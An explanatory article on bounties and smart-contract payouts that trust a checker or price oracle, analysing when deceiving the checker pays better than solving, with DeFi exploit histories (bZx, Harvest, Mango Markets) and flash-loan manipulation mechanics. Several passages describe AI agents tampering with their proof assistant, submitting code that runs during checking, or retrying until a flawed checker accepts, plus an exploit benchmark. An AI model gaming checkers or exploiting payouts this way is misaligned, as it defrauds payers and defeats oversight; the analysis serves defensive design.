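# Automated payouts that trust a checker, and what happens when AI solvers compete for them

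## What is an automated payout, and what does it trust?

An automated payout is a payment that a program releases when an entry passes a test. The payer sets money aside and states in advance what counts as success. A solver, which may be a person, an AI agent or a team of both, submits an entry. A checker accepts, rejects or scores the entry, and a payout rule uses that result to determine the payment's amount, recipient and timing, and whether anyone can stop it. Bounties for mathematical proofs can work this way, as can data-science competitions, coins that go to whoever finds the right number, and loans that a program grants against collateral.

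The checker tests a condition that someone wrote to represent the task. Any difference between the condition and the task is a specification gap, and a solver who finds one may be able to collect the payout without doing the task.

### One bounty, from deposit to payment

*Blockchain theorem bounties* (Fomin, 2024), a thread on the Lean forum, presented a small working example called TheoremMarketplace. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software in which people write mathematical proofs that a machine can check step by step. On TheoremMarketplace, a payer could put play money on a theorem, and anyone with a correct proof could claim the money. It ran on a test copy of the Ethereum blockchain.

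A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers maintain, each with its own copy. Ethereum's ledger also holds programs called smart contracts, each with its own address and balance. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, compares them to a vending machine, which gives a snack to anyone who puts in the money and makes a selection, with no shopkeeper involved.

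The payer sends coins to the contract together with a theorem written in Lean's language. Fomin's opening offers included the theorems that any number times one is itself and that reversing a list twice restores it. A solver then submits a proof by calling a function of the contract. The contract cannot check the proof itself, so it sends a request to a program on an ordinary computer outside the blockchain. In the first version, that program pasted the theorem and the proof into one file, ran Lean on it and checked the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. It also searched for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If both checks passed, the program called the contract's "fulfill" function, which sent the coins to the solver.

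Bolton Bailey, a member of the forum, collected 0.2 test coins on the day of the announcement, for proving that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. Bailey was puzzled at first to see no money in the transaction. That transaction had only made the request; the coins arrived in another one, which the callback had triggered. (The service later moved to stricter checkers, and in January 2026 it still ran on play money.)

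Ten years earlier, the cryptographers Kumaresan and Bentov had described much the same pipeline in general terms in *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations*. They divide a conditional payment into three phases. The payer deposits coins along with a condition φ and a deadline. The receiver claims the coins by publishing data w that satisfies the condition, written φ(w) = 1. If the deadline passes without a valid claim, the coins go back to the payer. TheoremMarketplace had no such refund.

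### Why the checker sat outside the contract

Every computer on the Ethereum network has to reach the same result when it runs a contract. If a contract could fetch a figure from a website, two computers might read different values a second apart, and their copies of the ledger would disagree. Collins explains in *Oracles* that contracts therefore use only data already on the blockchain, and that anything else has to come through an oracle. An oracle is an application that obtains outside information, or does a computation too heavy for the blockchain, and writes the result onto the ledger, where every computer reads the same value. Fomin's machine running Lean was the kind of oracle that does a computation.

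Putting the checker inside the contract would avoid the oracle, but running it there would cost money. In *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (2017), Brown, Kunčar and Urban proposed a proof market in which the contract itself would check proofs. They chose Metamath, a proof system so simple that its checker takes 300 lines of Python, and estimated that checking its main library of 20,000 lemmas on Ethereum would cost about $2 million, or roughly $100 a lemma. Lean is a far bigger program, and contracts are limited to 24 kilobytes according to *Introduction to smart contracts*, though developers can work around that limit.

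So the verdict came from a single machine that one person controlled. Collins points out that users of an oracle with a single operator cannot confirm that its answers are correct, and that even a reputable operator can become dishonest or be hacked. Fomin disliked the arrangement for the same reason, "since the whole point of blockchain is minimizing trust". The contract removed the need to trust the payer to pay, but it required trust in the person running Lean instead.

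### What the payer relies on

The operator's honesty is only part of it. Four things have to hold before the money buys the task:

1. The condition matches the task. Bailey once put a bounty on a garbled version of the theorem that π is transcendental; it asserted that no polynomial at all equals zero at π, and the zero polynomial does, so nobody could ever win the money.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an entry that fails its stated condition. Lean experts broke Fomin's first checker.
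3. Nobody has tampered with the checker's inputs or surroundings. In August 2026 an attacker borrowed $120.4 million from the lending service Tectonic against collateral whose price the attacker had manipulated, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).
4. The payment reaches the real solver. On a public network a bystander may be able to copy a proof out of a pending transaction and send it again with a higher fee and the bystander's own address, a danger that Fomin conceded when Bailey raised it.

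Soundness has an exact definition in cryptography. Suppose a worker receives an input u, returns a result y that should equal f(u), and attaches some evidence ψ. In the definition that Kumaresan and Bentov use, the scheme is sound if, for any cheating worker with realistic computing power, the probability that

f(u) ≠ y and Verify(u, y, ψ) = 1

is negligible. That is, the chance of a wrong result passing shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, a number that designers can raise to make cheating harder. A separate requirement, correctness, is that honest work always passes. A checker that rejected everything would be perfectly sound and of no use to anyone. Neither property bears on whether f was the right function to ask for.

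A badly worded bounty endangers only its own deposit, but an unsound checker endangers the deposits of everyone who uses it, however well they worded their bounties. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, answered Fomin's announcement by asking for a bounty on False, the statement that by definition has no proof, so that people could start pointing out holes in the checker. Another member, Geoffrey Irving, asked whether all the bounties were not already bounties for False. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver who gets the checker to accept a proof of False can claim every bounty on offer.

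### Why mistakes are hard to undo

When a competition pays by bank transfer, its organisers can check the winning entry before sending the money, and a bank can sometimes recall the payment afterwards. A smart contract pays as soon as its condition is met. Each new block of transactions builds on the ones before it, so a payment can be undone only if the computers that run the network abandon part of their shared transaction history.

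This happened recently in the Tectonic attack. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026; the headline gives a lower loss than the article) describes how someone drove the price of a thinly traded token up about 100-fold within minutes and borrowed against it. The operators of Cronos, the blockchain on which Tectonic ran, halted the network and rewound it by 10,961 blocks, almost two hours. This reversed about $111.2 million of the loss, but it also erased every unrelated transaction from that period and could not recover the $9.19 million that had already moved to other blockchains. Daodu argues that such a reversal is impractical on Bitcoin and Ethereum because nobody can coordinate the thousands of independent parties that run them.

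Some tokens have an issuer who can freeze them. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) reported that after hackers stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, Tether and Circle froze part of it because they had kept central control over their coins. Billions more stayed out of reach, although anyone could watch the stolen tokens move on public blockchains. A payer who uses a smart contract should assume that a wrong verdict is final unless the payout rule itself includes a delay or a way to stop the payment.

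### Kinds of checker

Checkers vary widely in how much of their verdict an outsider can reproduce. The most reproducible verdicts come from computations that anyone can repeat. Kumaresan and Bentov mention Bitcoin users who offered bounties for hash collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that produce the same output from a standard fingerprinting function. Finding a pair may take enormous effort, but checking one only requires running the function twice. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this difference a generator–verifier gap and note that most open problems in mathematics lack it because they ask for a proof of a general statement rather than a specific object.

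A formal proof check can be applied to many of those problems. The proof assistant's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows from the rules, and an outsider with the same software can rerun the check. Adamczewski and Bloom used this method to test AI systems on 68 conjectures of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose, and they assumed that an entrant might cheat. An AI agent could alter its own copy of the proof assistant, Lean, or submit a file that runs other code while Lean processes it. So they let only the proof's text leave the agent's workspace, and had a separate program, Comparator, compile it in a sandbox and run it through the kernel again. They still had to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

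In a prediction contest scored on hidden data, the organiser keeps back some cases with known answers and counts how many an entry gets right. Publishing the answers during the contest would spoil it, so outsiders cannot repeat the scoring while it runs and must trust the organiser to keep the data secret and score honestly. In a contest for fast programs, the organiser runs each entry, checks that its output is right and measures how long it took. The output is easy to check, but the measured time depends on the machine, what else it is running, and who controls the clock.

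A price feed supplies a number that a contract treats as fact, such as a token's price in dollars. Even a feed that reports the market price accurately can mislead a lender if someone has just moved that price.

When no program can settle a question, a vote or a judge can. In some oracle networks, as Collins describes them, participants stake tokens on an answer, the majority's answer becomes official, and anyone who answered differently loses their stake to the others. This rewards agreement but cannot stop participants from following the majority without looking at the question. Experts look more closely but cost more. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 written proofs, with two or three referees per proof. The referees could weigh novelty and clarity as well as correctness, but their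 judgments were subjective, and evaluating each new system would take the same labour again.

### When the check is the task, and when it only resembles it

When the task is to factor a number, passing the check is the same as completing the task. The solver submits two whole numbers greater than one, and the checker only has to multiply them and compare the product with the target. Even here, the check matches the payer's goal only if the payer wants the factors themselves. A payer who wanted evidence of a better factoring method would also end up paying for stolen factors.

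Even in a slightly more complex numerical task, a checker can accept an entry that doesn't solve the problem. HorizonMath, a set of largely unsolved problems that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, includes constants for which nobody has proved an exact formula. Its checker compares a proposed formula with the known value to many digits, so an entrant could pass by typing in the digits. HorizonMath therefore also uses a language model to reject such entries. Passing both checks is strong evidence that a formula is correct, but it doesn't prove it.

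A formal proof still leaves uncertainty about the statement it proves. A proof assistant's acceptance shows that the proof fits the statement as encoded, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this alone does not show that the encoding means what its author intended. Encoding errors of this kind are called misformalizations. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of 7,559 statements in Lean begun at Google DeepMind, counts 291 that contributors have found and fixed. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an endless list of coefficients, with zeros above the highest power, and zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. Any theorem beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then have been true only because there were none. In other cases the original English was flawed. Erdős Problem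 728, for example, was trivial when read literally.

An audit of 100 statements from the library, excluding open problems, found at least 14 unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove than intended. Four were impossible to prove as written, so a bounty on them would have gone unclaimed, like Bailey's. Only three weakened the claim, which is the error that lets a solver collect a bounty for proving less than the payer wanted. This error rate is fairly reassuring for a benchmark but less so for a payer, because solvers who can choose among many bounties will look for the weakened statements.

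"Build a good model" is even further from anything a program can test. The payer wants accurate predictions on new cases, but the checker has only a fixed sample of old ones. A model can score well by fitting quirks of that sample that new cases will not share.

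## When does deceiving the checker pay better than doing the task?

A solver who knows that the check falls short of the task can put effort into either one. Let B be all the money that one checker guards, c the cost of finding a flaw in it, d the chance that somebody catches the attack before the money moves, and F the penalty in that case, such as a forfeited deposit, a fine or a ban. The attacker collects B with probability 1 − d, loses F with probability d, and pays c either way. On average, then, an attack makes money when

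(1 − d)B > c + dF.

Honest work might still pay better. If H is the profit from solving honestly, a solver who cares only about money will attack when

(1 − d)B − c − dF > H.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a foundation posts 200 bounties of $500 each behind one checker, so B is $100,000. Solving a bounty honestly costs $300, which leaves a profit of $200 per bounty, or $40,000 in total. Finding a flaw that lets false solutions pass the checker costs $20,000. The attacker is anonymous and has no deposit at stake, so F is zero.

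If there is no chance of detection, the attack earns $80,000, twice as much as honest work. The two earn the same when the chance of detection is 40%. Between 40% and 80%, an attack is still profitable, but honest work earns more. The table shows the attacker's expected profit for three costs of finding the flaw, which can be compared with the $40,000 from honest work.

| Cost of finding the flaw | No detection | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
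|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $98,000 | $73,000 | $48,000 | $23,000 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | −$10,000 | −$35,000 |

A penalty of $50,000 would lower the break-even point for the $20,000 flaw from 40% to about 27%, but the payer has to be able to collect it. In the protocols of Kumaresan and Bentov, the parties deposit coins in advance, so a cheat caught by the other side has something to lose.

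### One flaw opens every bounty

A $20,000 attack loses money on a single $500 bounty, but when 200 bounties share a checker, the attacker can spread that cost over all of them. With these numbers and no detection, the attack starts to make money at 41 bounties and beats honest solving at 67, so whoever posts the 67th bounty makes the other 66 less safe.

The example also favors honest work by assuming that one solver wins all 200 bounties. If ten equally fast solvers compete, each can expect to win 20 bounties and make a profit of $4,000. An attacker still takes all the money, so attacking now pays better unless the chance of detection exceeds 76%.

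Raising the prizes doesn't fix this. Each extra dollar in the pot adds 1 − d dollars to the attacker's expected winnings, but only ten cents to the expected winnings of each of the ten honest solvers. Higher rewards do attract honest effort. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, found that an increase drew in a few highly productive newcomers and brought more high-value reports. But the same increase would also make it worth searching longer for a way around the checker.

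The other option is to keep the prize pool small. Mario Carneiro, who develops proof checkers, warned Fomin not to put much value behind a theorem-bounty programme because it would be "cleaned out several times". Niels Voss, another member of the forum, thought that if the pool stayed small enough, losing it occasionally would be a tolerable way to learn what was wrong with the checker.

### Reporting a flaw or using it

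Someone who has found a flaw has already spent c, so c no longer affects the choice between reporting the flaw and attacking. If the payer offers a reward R for reporting flaws, reporting pays better than attacking when R exceeds (1 − d)B − dF.

Rewards often fall far short of that. *Cutting Corners*, an anonymous and openly polemical Rekt News article, gives the example of Cork Protocol, a financial service run by smart contracts. Cork's top bounty was $100,000, and in May 2025 an attacker took about $12 million. If the attacker faced no penalty, reporting the flaw would have paid better only for someone who expected an attack to fail more than 99% of the time.

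Mitchell Amador, who runs the bounty platform Immunefi, recommends offering about 10% of the funds at risk. At that rate, if there is no penalty for a failed attack, stealing the funds pays better on average than reporting the flaw unless the attack has at least a 90% chance of failing. If the penalty equals the funds at risk, the threshold falls to 45%. The 10% rule therefore depends heavily on the law and the finder's conscience. Stolen money can also be hard to keep, which makes theft less attractive. The attacker who took $7.5 million from the crypto exchange KiloEx returned it in exchange for a $750,000 reward.

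### Which cost does AI lower faster?

AI can make both honest solving and attacking cheaper. For the solver who could win all 200 bounties, if only the cost of finding the flaw falls tenfold, to $2,000, attacking pays better up to a 58% chance of detection instead of 40%. If only the cost of honest solving falls tenfold, to $30 a bounty, honest solving earns $94,000 and beats attacking even with no chance of detection. If both costs fall tenfold, a 5% chance of detection is enough to make honest solving pay better.

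That last result depends on the lack of competition. With ten solvers sharing the work, each earns $9,400 from honest solving, and an attack pays better as long as the chance of detection is below about 89%. But fast honest solvers also reduce the money left in the pot, which is all an attacker can take.

Evidence on the two costs is patchy. *BountyBench* (2025) tested AI agents on real software flaws that had carried bounties. Counting each bounty once, the agents earned $14,793.50 for patching already reported flaws, but only $5,825 for finding flaws without hints. Finding flaws then became much easier. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites public figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that its Mythos Preview model later identified 271 bugs for a single release.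 These bug counts don't measure the cost of attacking a payout, which researchers have measured for smart contracts.

Pesoli and colleagues also split the cost of a finding into parts. If a search produces N suspected flaws and a fraction π of them are real, then

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating suspects + cost of validating them) / (N × π).

AI has made it easy to find suspected flaws in software, so much of the remaining work for defenders is sorting the real flaws from the false ones. Someone attacking an automated payout may avoid most of that work. If the checker is public, the attacker can run a private copy and see at once whether a trick gets through. The effort needed to attack such a checker could therefore fall faster than the effort needed to find bugs in general.

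### When honest solvers empty the pot

When solutions become cheap to produce, a payer can overspend even if everyone is honest. Payers tend to base prizes on what the work costs people, and budgets on how many claims people can make. The foundation in the example might budget $10,000 a year for 20 claims. Once a solution costs $30 to produce, a single team could claim all 200 bounties in a week. The foundation would get its solutions, but it would have paid $500 for each $30 of work and have nothing left for harder problems.

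The problem is worse when every result makes more work for the payer. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support, had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, with 80% of payouts for discoveries and 20% for fixes. It stopped taking submissions in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, the platform behind it, said that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. The software project Node.js had relied on the fund since 2016, so it had to pause its own bounties, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

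Many of the extra reports were worthless. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that the queue at the platform Bugcrowd grew by 334% in three weeks, and that the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Several platforms now require working demonstrations, deposits or a record of valid reports.

Oyama and colleagues model a drawback of such rules, which burden honest researchers but not criminals who exploit flaws directly, without using the platform. In their numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. If reports cost the software company nothing to process, its total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers reach more of the serious flaws first. If processing is expensive enough, stricter rules save the company money. The numbers are illustrative, and the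 model leaves out the junk reports that the rules are meant to stop.

In the attack-or-solve comparison, this kind of entry rule lowers H, which makes attacking relatively more attractive. A deposit on entries to an automated payout works differently because attackers must submit entries too.

### The verifier's dilemma

The chance of detection, d, also depends on whether anyone checks. On some blockchains, operators called miners race to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. The other miners are supposed to check the new block, but nobody pays them to do it, and checking delays their start on the next block. A miner who skips the check gets a head start but risks building on an invalid block that the others will reject. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the "verifier's dilemma".

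*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much a miner gains by not checking blocks on Ethereum, which still used miners then. In its model, ten equal miners compete, a new block appears every 12 seconds, and checking it takes 3.18 seconds. If all blocks are valid and one miner stops checking, that miner's share of the rewards rises from 10% to 12.2%. The effect was small at the block sizes of the time, but it grows as blocks get larger. In July 2015, invalid branches of Bitcoin's ledger persisted because many miners were building on blocks they had not verified, as Wilcox (2015) recounted a week later on a developers' mailing list.

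Paying people to check doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose a check costs C, catching a cheat earns the checker R, and missing one costs the checker L. If solvers cheat with probability p, checking is worthwhile only when p(R + L) > C. *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models for smart contracts, shows that in the equilibrium of such a game, the solver cheats with probability C/(R + L) and the checker checks only some of the time. If a check costs $1, a catch pays $90 and a miss costs $10 (again invented figures), the solver cheats on one in every hundred submissions. Below that rate, checking loses money, so a rational checker stops. A bigger reward lowers the rate but can't bring it to zero.

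Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, reject two obvious remedies. Paying for every check attracts checkers but gives them no reason to look carefully, and paying only for errors fails when nobody expects to find any. Their system, TrueBit, makes solvers submit a deliberately wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever spots it. The jackpot has to cover all the checks that found nothing, so if each check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000. They estimated that customers would have to pay a surcharge of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. The jackpot also creates a new reason to cheat, and they call it the system's "Achilles' heel".

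Faster checks also help. Alharby and colleagues calculated that checking transactions in parallel on four processors would cut the lazy miner's gain from about 22% to 12%.

### Paying for the part that a program can measure

A solver can also get paid without finding any bug, by working only on what the checker measures. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem more precisely in 1991: when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, has reason to neglect everything the test leaves out. Employers sometimes do better by paying a flat wage.

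Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, apply this reasoning to contests with AI. In their model a contestant's average score is

ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ),

where a is creative effort, which achieves more for contestants with greater expertise θ, and b is mechanical effort, such as trying endless settings of a standard program, which achieves more as AI capability γ rises. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score. While AI is weak, experts score higher. Once AI is strong enough, even experts put all their effort into the mechanical part, and the scores no longer show who has expertise. Competition makes weaker contestants do more mechanical work than they would do alone, with no more creative work to go with it.

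Qiu and colleagues tested part of this on about 1,500 programs that contestants had shared from 28 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform. They used a language model to count the creative and mechanical techniques in each program. Contestants with higher skill ratings used more creative techniques than lower-rated contestants did, but about the same number of mechanical ones. The competitions ran from 2010 to 2021, so the results only cover contests held when AI was weak.

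They advise organisers to make prizes steeper, with larger gaps between the top ranks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Everyone Can Submit*, which starts from the sharp rise in entries on Kaggle and the freelance site Freelancer since ChatGPT appeared. They find that if the cost of effort rises in proportion to performance, organisers get the best single entry by shortlisting two contestants and giving the whole prize to the winner. This assumes that the organiser can judge ability beforehand.

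Neither model includes a broken checker. In Qiu and colleagues' model, mechanical effort brings diminishing gains, so a contestant chasing a big prize eventually has to add creative work. Exploiting a flaw that gives the top score has no such limit, and a single large prize for the highest score makes the flaw more valuable to exploit. Large top prizes therefore suit contests in which the organiser can inspect the winning entry before paying.

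### What the inequality leaves out

Many solvers care about more than money. In the model that Oyama and colleagues build on, a researcher who reports a flaw gains reputation as well as the bounty. They also cite Sridhar and Ng's analysis of more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programmes, which found that the size of bounties had only a weak effect on how many reports researchers submitted. Concern for reputation can keep a known researcher honest, but it does little to restrain someone who can open a new anonymous account for each attack.

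Solvers' honesty also affects whether they deceive the checker, though it is hard to measure. Fomin invited Lean experts to break the first checker, and they did so for play money, so the episode is weak evidence of what strangers would do for real money.

Developers train many AI models to refuse to help with attacks, which has the same effect as raising c for a solver who depends on such a model. The size of the increase depends on two things the payer usually doesn't know: whether the training holds when the model is under pressure to score well, and whether the solver can switch to a less restrained model.

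Some solvers exploit a flaw without meaning to. An agent may keep generating attempts until the checker accepts one. If one attempt in a thousand is a real solution, and one wrong attempt in a thousand passes, about half of the accepted entries will be wrong. On an easy task, where half of all attempts are right, only about one in a thousand entries accepted by the same checker would be wrong. Penalties don't deter this kind of exploit, because the agent's operator may believe that the solution is real.

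## What does the record of DeFi exploits show about trusting an oracle?

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and other financial services run by smart contracts. Attackers have used false prices to take money from it since at least 2020, so it has a long record of what happens when large sums depend on an oracle's answer.

A DeFi loan is an automated payout. The borrower deposits coins as collateral, an oracle supplies their price, and the contract lends up to a fixed share of their value. The lender wants collateral that would cover the loan if the borrower never repaid it, but the contract checks only whether the number of coins times the quoted price is large enough. Borrowers are usually anonymous and the contract can't pursue them for the debt, so the lender has no other protection if the price is wrong.

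### How a thin market misprices collateral

Many coins trade in automated pools. A common type of pool holds x dollars and y coins, quotes a price of x/y, and accepts any trade that leaves the product xy unchanged (apart from fees). If a buyer adds a fraction s to the pool's dollars, the pool ends up with x(1 + s) dollars and y/(1 + s) coins, so the new price is

(x/y)(1 + s)².

Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000 coins, which trade at $100 everywhere. An attacker pays in another $100,000 and receives 500 coins, which raises the pool's price to $400. If a lending contract reads its price from this pool and lends 75% of the value of collateral, the attacker can deposit the 500 coins, which the contract values at $200,000, and borrow $150,000. The attacker never repays the loan and makes a $50,000 profit. Other traders soon bring the price back to $100, and the lender is left with $50,000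 of coins against a $150,000 loan.

In general, a borrower gains by abandoning the collateral when λp′ > p, where λ is the share of the collateral's value that the contract lends, p′ is the coin price the contract reads, and p is the price the borrower paid. If the contract lends 75%, the borrower gains when the price is inflated by more than a third, provided that moving it costs little.

The attacker in this example needed $100,000 to start with, but flash loans removed that requirement. The borrower must repay a flash loan within the same blockchain transaction, or the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The flash lender therefore takes almost no risk and can lend millions to a stranger without collateral. The attacker borrows $100,000, moves the price, takes the $150,000 loan, repays the $100,000 and keeps the rest.

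Doing everything in one transaction also prevents other traders from correcting the price halfway through and gives the lender no time to react. In the attack-or-solve inequality, flash loans remove capital from the attacker's costs, make a failed attempt almost free, and leave little chance of detection before the money moves.

### bZx and Harvest Finance

On 18 February 2020 an attacker manipulated the price feed of bZx, a lending service on Ethereum. Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the trades from the public ledger in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2021). The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether, Ethereum's own coin, and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a coin meant to be worth one dollar. The markets that supplied bZx's prices had so little sUSD for sale that these purchases pushed it to about two and a half times its normal price.

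The attacker bought far more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price, deposited about 1.1 million sUSD with bZx as collateral, and borrowed about 6,800 ether. At the normal price, the collateral was worth only about 4,100 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had made about 2,380 ether, then worth roughly $635,000. Three days earlier, someone had made about $350,000 from bZx with another flash loan, though that attack also depended on a bug in a safety check.

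Harvest Finance lost far more on 26 October 2020, from a much smaller price movement. Harvest pooled its users' dollar-linked coins, invested them and gave each user shares in the pool. Its contract valued the shares using current prices in a trading pool run by another service, Curve. According to Harvest's post-mortem, the attacker used flash loans to make a large trade on Curve that lowered the value of a Harvest share by about 1%. The attacker bought shares with about $50 million, reversed the trade on Curve and sold the shares at the restored price.

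One such round earned about $619,000. The attacker repeated it across 30 transactions in a few minutes, and Harvest put the total loss at $33.8 million. Harvest had a safeguard that blocked deposits and withdrawals if prices on Curve had moved by more than 3%, but the attacker stayed below the limit and made up for the small margin with volume. A tolerance that looks harmless for an ordinary deposit can be expensive when an attacker can borrow $50 million for a few seconds.

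### Mango Markets

On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded on Mango Markets without needing a flash loan. Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain with its own thinly traded coin, MNGO. According to a complaint later filed by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Eisenberg funded two accounts with $5 million each, and one sold the other a very large number of perpetuals, contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO. At that point, if the price had risen, the buying account would have gained as much as the selling account lost.

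Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the three outside exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, and the token's price rose more than 13-fold within an hour. Mango counted the winning account's paper profit as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other users' coins against it and left the losing account to fail.

Mango's oracle had worked as designed, reporting prices at which people were actually trading MNGO. But the lender needed the price it could get by selling the collateral, and nobody could have sold a position of that size at anything near the quoted price.

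### Was it a crime to use the rules as written?

Eisenberg publicly acknowledged the trades and called them a "successful and legal trading strategy". He returned about $67 million to Mango under a settlement, which Mango later said it had accepted under duress, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

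On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which left the government free to try again. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a false representation.

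DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains that the acquittal was based on how little Mango had required of its users. Mango had no terms of service, and Judge Subramanian found no evidence that anyone who pressed its "borrow" button promised to repay. The button could just as well have read "access collateral". Prosecutors argued that pressing it gave a false impression of what the collateral was worth, but the judge answered that the platform had measured the value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

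The ruling gives some support to the view that "code is law", meaning that whatever a contract permits is allowed. But WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court let Mango's functions define what users could expect of one another only within Mango. The court judged the buying of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market.

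Prosecutors appealed the wire-fraud acquittal, and their brief of 22 December 2025 is the latest step on record. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent until they had repaid. They also compare Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans, and argue that a borrower who deceives the program deceives the people who rely on it. If the appeals court agrees, solvers who mislead an automated checker will have a much weaker defence.

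Other defendants have already relied on the ruling. Prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of taking $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum in 12 seconds by luring the bots with bait transactions and then changing what those transactions did. A lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno cited the Eisenberg acquittal and argued that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. A judge has since acquitted both brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

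A jury took the opposite view of a different theft. It took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over more than $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Analysts in 2021 had traced the loss to an arithmetic error in Uranium's own contract, so the code had allowed that transfer too. The law is therefore unsettled, and people can't safely assume they may keep a payout just because the contract allowed it.

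### What the usual defences failed to stop

DeFi developers responded to these attacks mainly with averaged prices, extra price sources and limits on borrowing. Each has helped, but lenders are still far from solving the problem. The attack on Tectonic in August 2026 worked much like the one on Mango almost four years earlier.

Averaging adds up the price over a period and divides by the period's length. If a contract uses a 30-minute average and a new block arrives every 12 seconds, an attacker who multiplies the price by ten for one block raises the average by only 6%. To double the average, the attacker would have to hold the price there for 200 seconds. A flash loan can't last that long, so the attacker must put up real money and risk it while others sell into the inflated price.

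Averaging the price over time would have stopped the bZx attack, but an attacker with enough capital can still manipulate the average. In April 2022 someone did this at the lender Inverse Finance and borrowed about $15.6 million. Very large price movements also distort an average, even when they are brief. If a price rises 100-fold for just three minutes, a 30-minute average still ends up at almost 11 times the original price. A longer average resists this better but takes longer to register a genuine crash, during which borrowers can deposit collapsing coins as collateral at an outdated price.

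Taking the middle price from several sources stops an attacker who can move only one of them. This protection could have helped the exchange Binance on 10 October 2025, when USDe, a dollar-linked coin, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own exchange's prices, so its system sold off positions that were sound at outside prices. The company paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation. Mango's oracle, however, already drew on three exchanges, and MNGO was so thinly traded on all of them that one person could move all three prices.

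A borrowing cap limits how much a contract will lend against one kind of coin, or how much of that coin it will accept. In the invented example, a $50,000 cap would have kept the lender's loss to $50,000 or less, however high the price went. The cap doesn't correct the price, and a lender that accepts 20 thinly traded coins could still lose the total of all 20 caps. A cap that was suitable when it was set can also be too high by the day of an attack, because trading in a small coin can dry up. Still, it is the only one of the three defences that limits the damage when the oracle is badly wrong.

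### Can AI agents do this?

Two research groups have turned thefts of this kind into tests for AI. Smart contracts suit this well because a researcher can copy a blockchain as it stood just before a theft, give an agent access to the copy and count how much simulated money the agent takes. The tests cover many kinds of contract flaws, so their scores don't directly measure skill at manipulating prices.

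In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack, and passed if its balance rose by at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own coin. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

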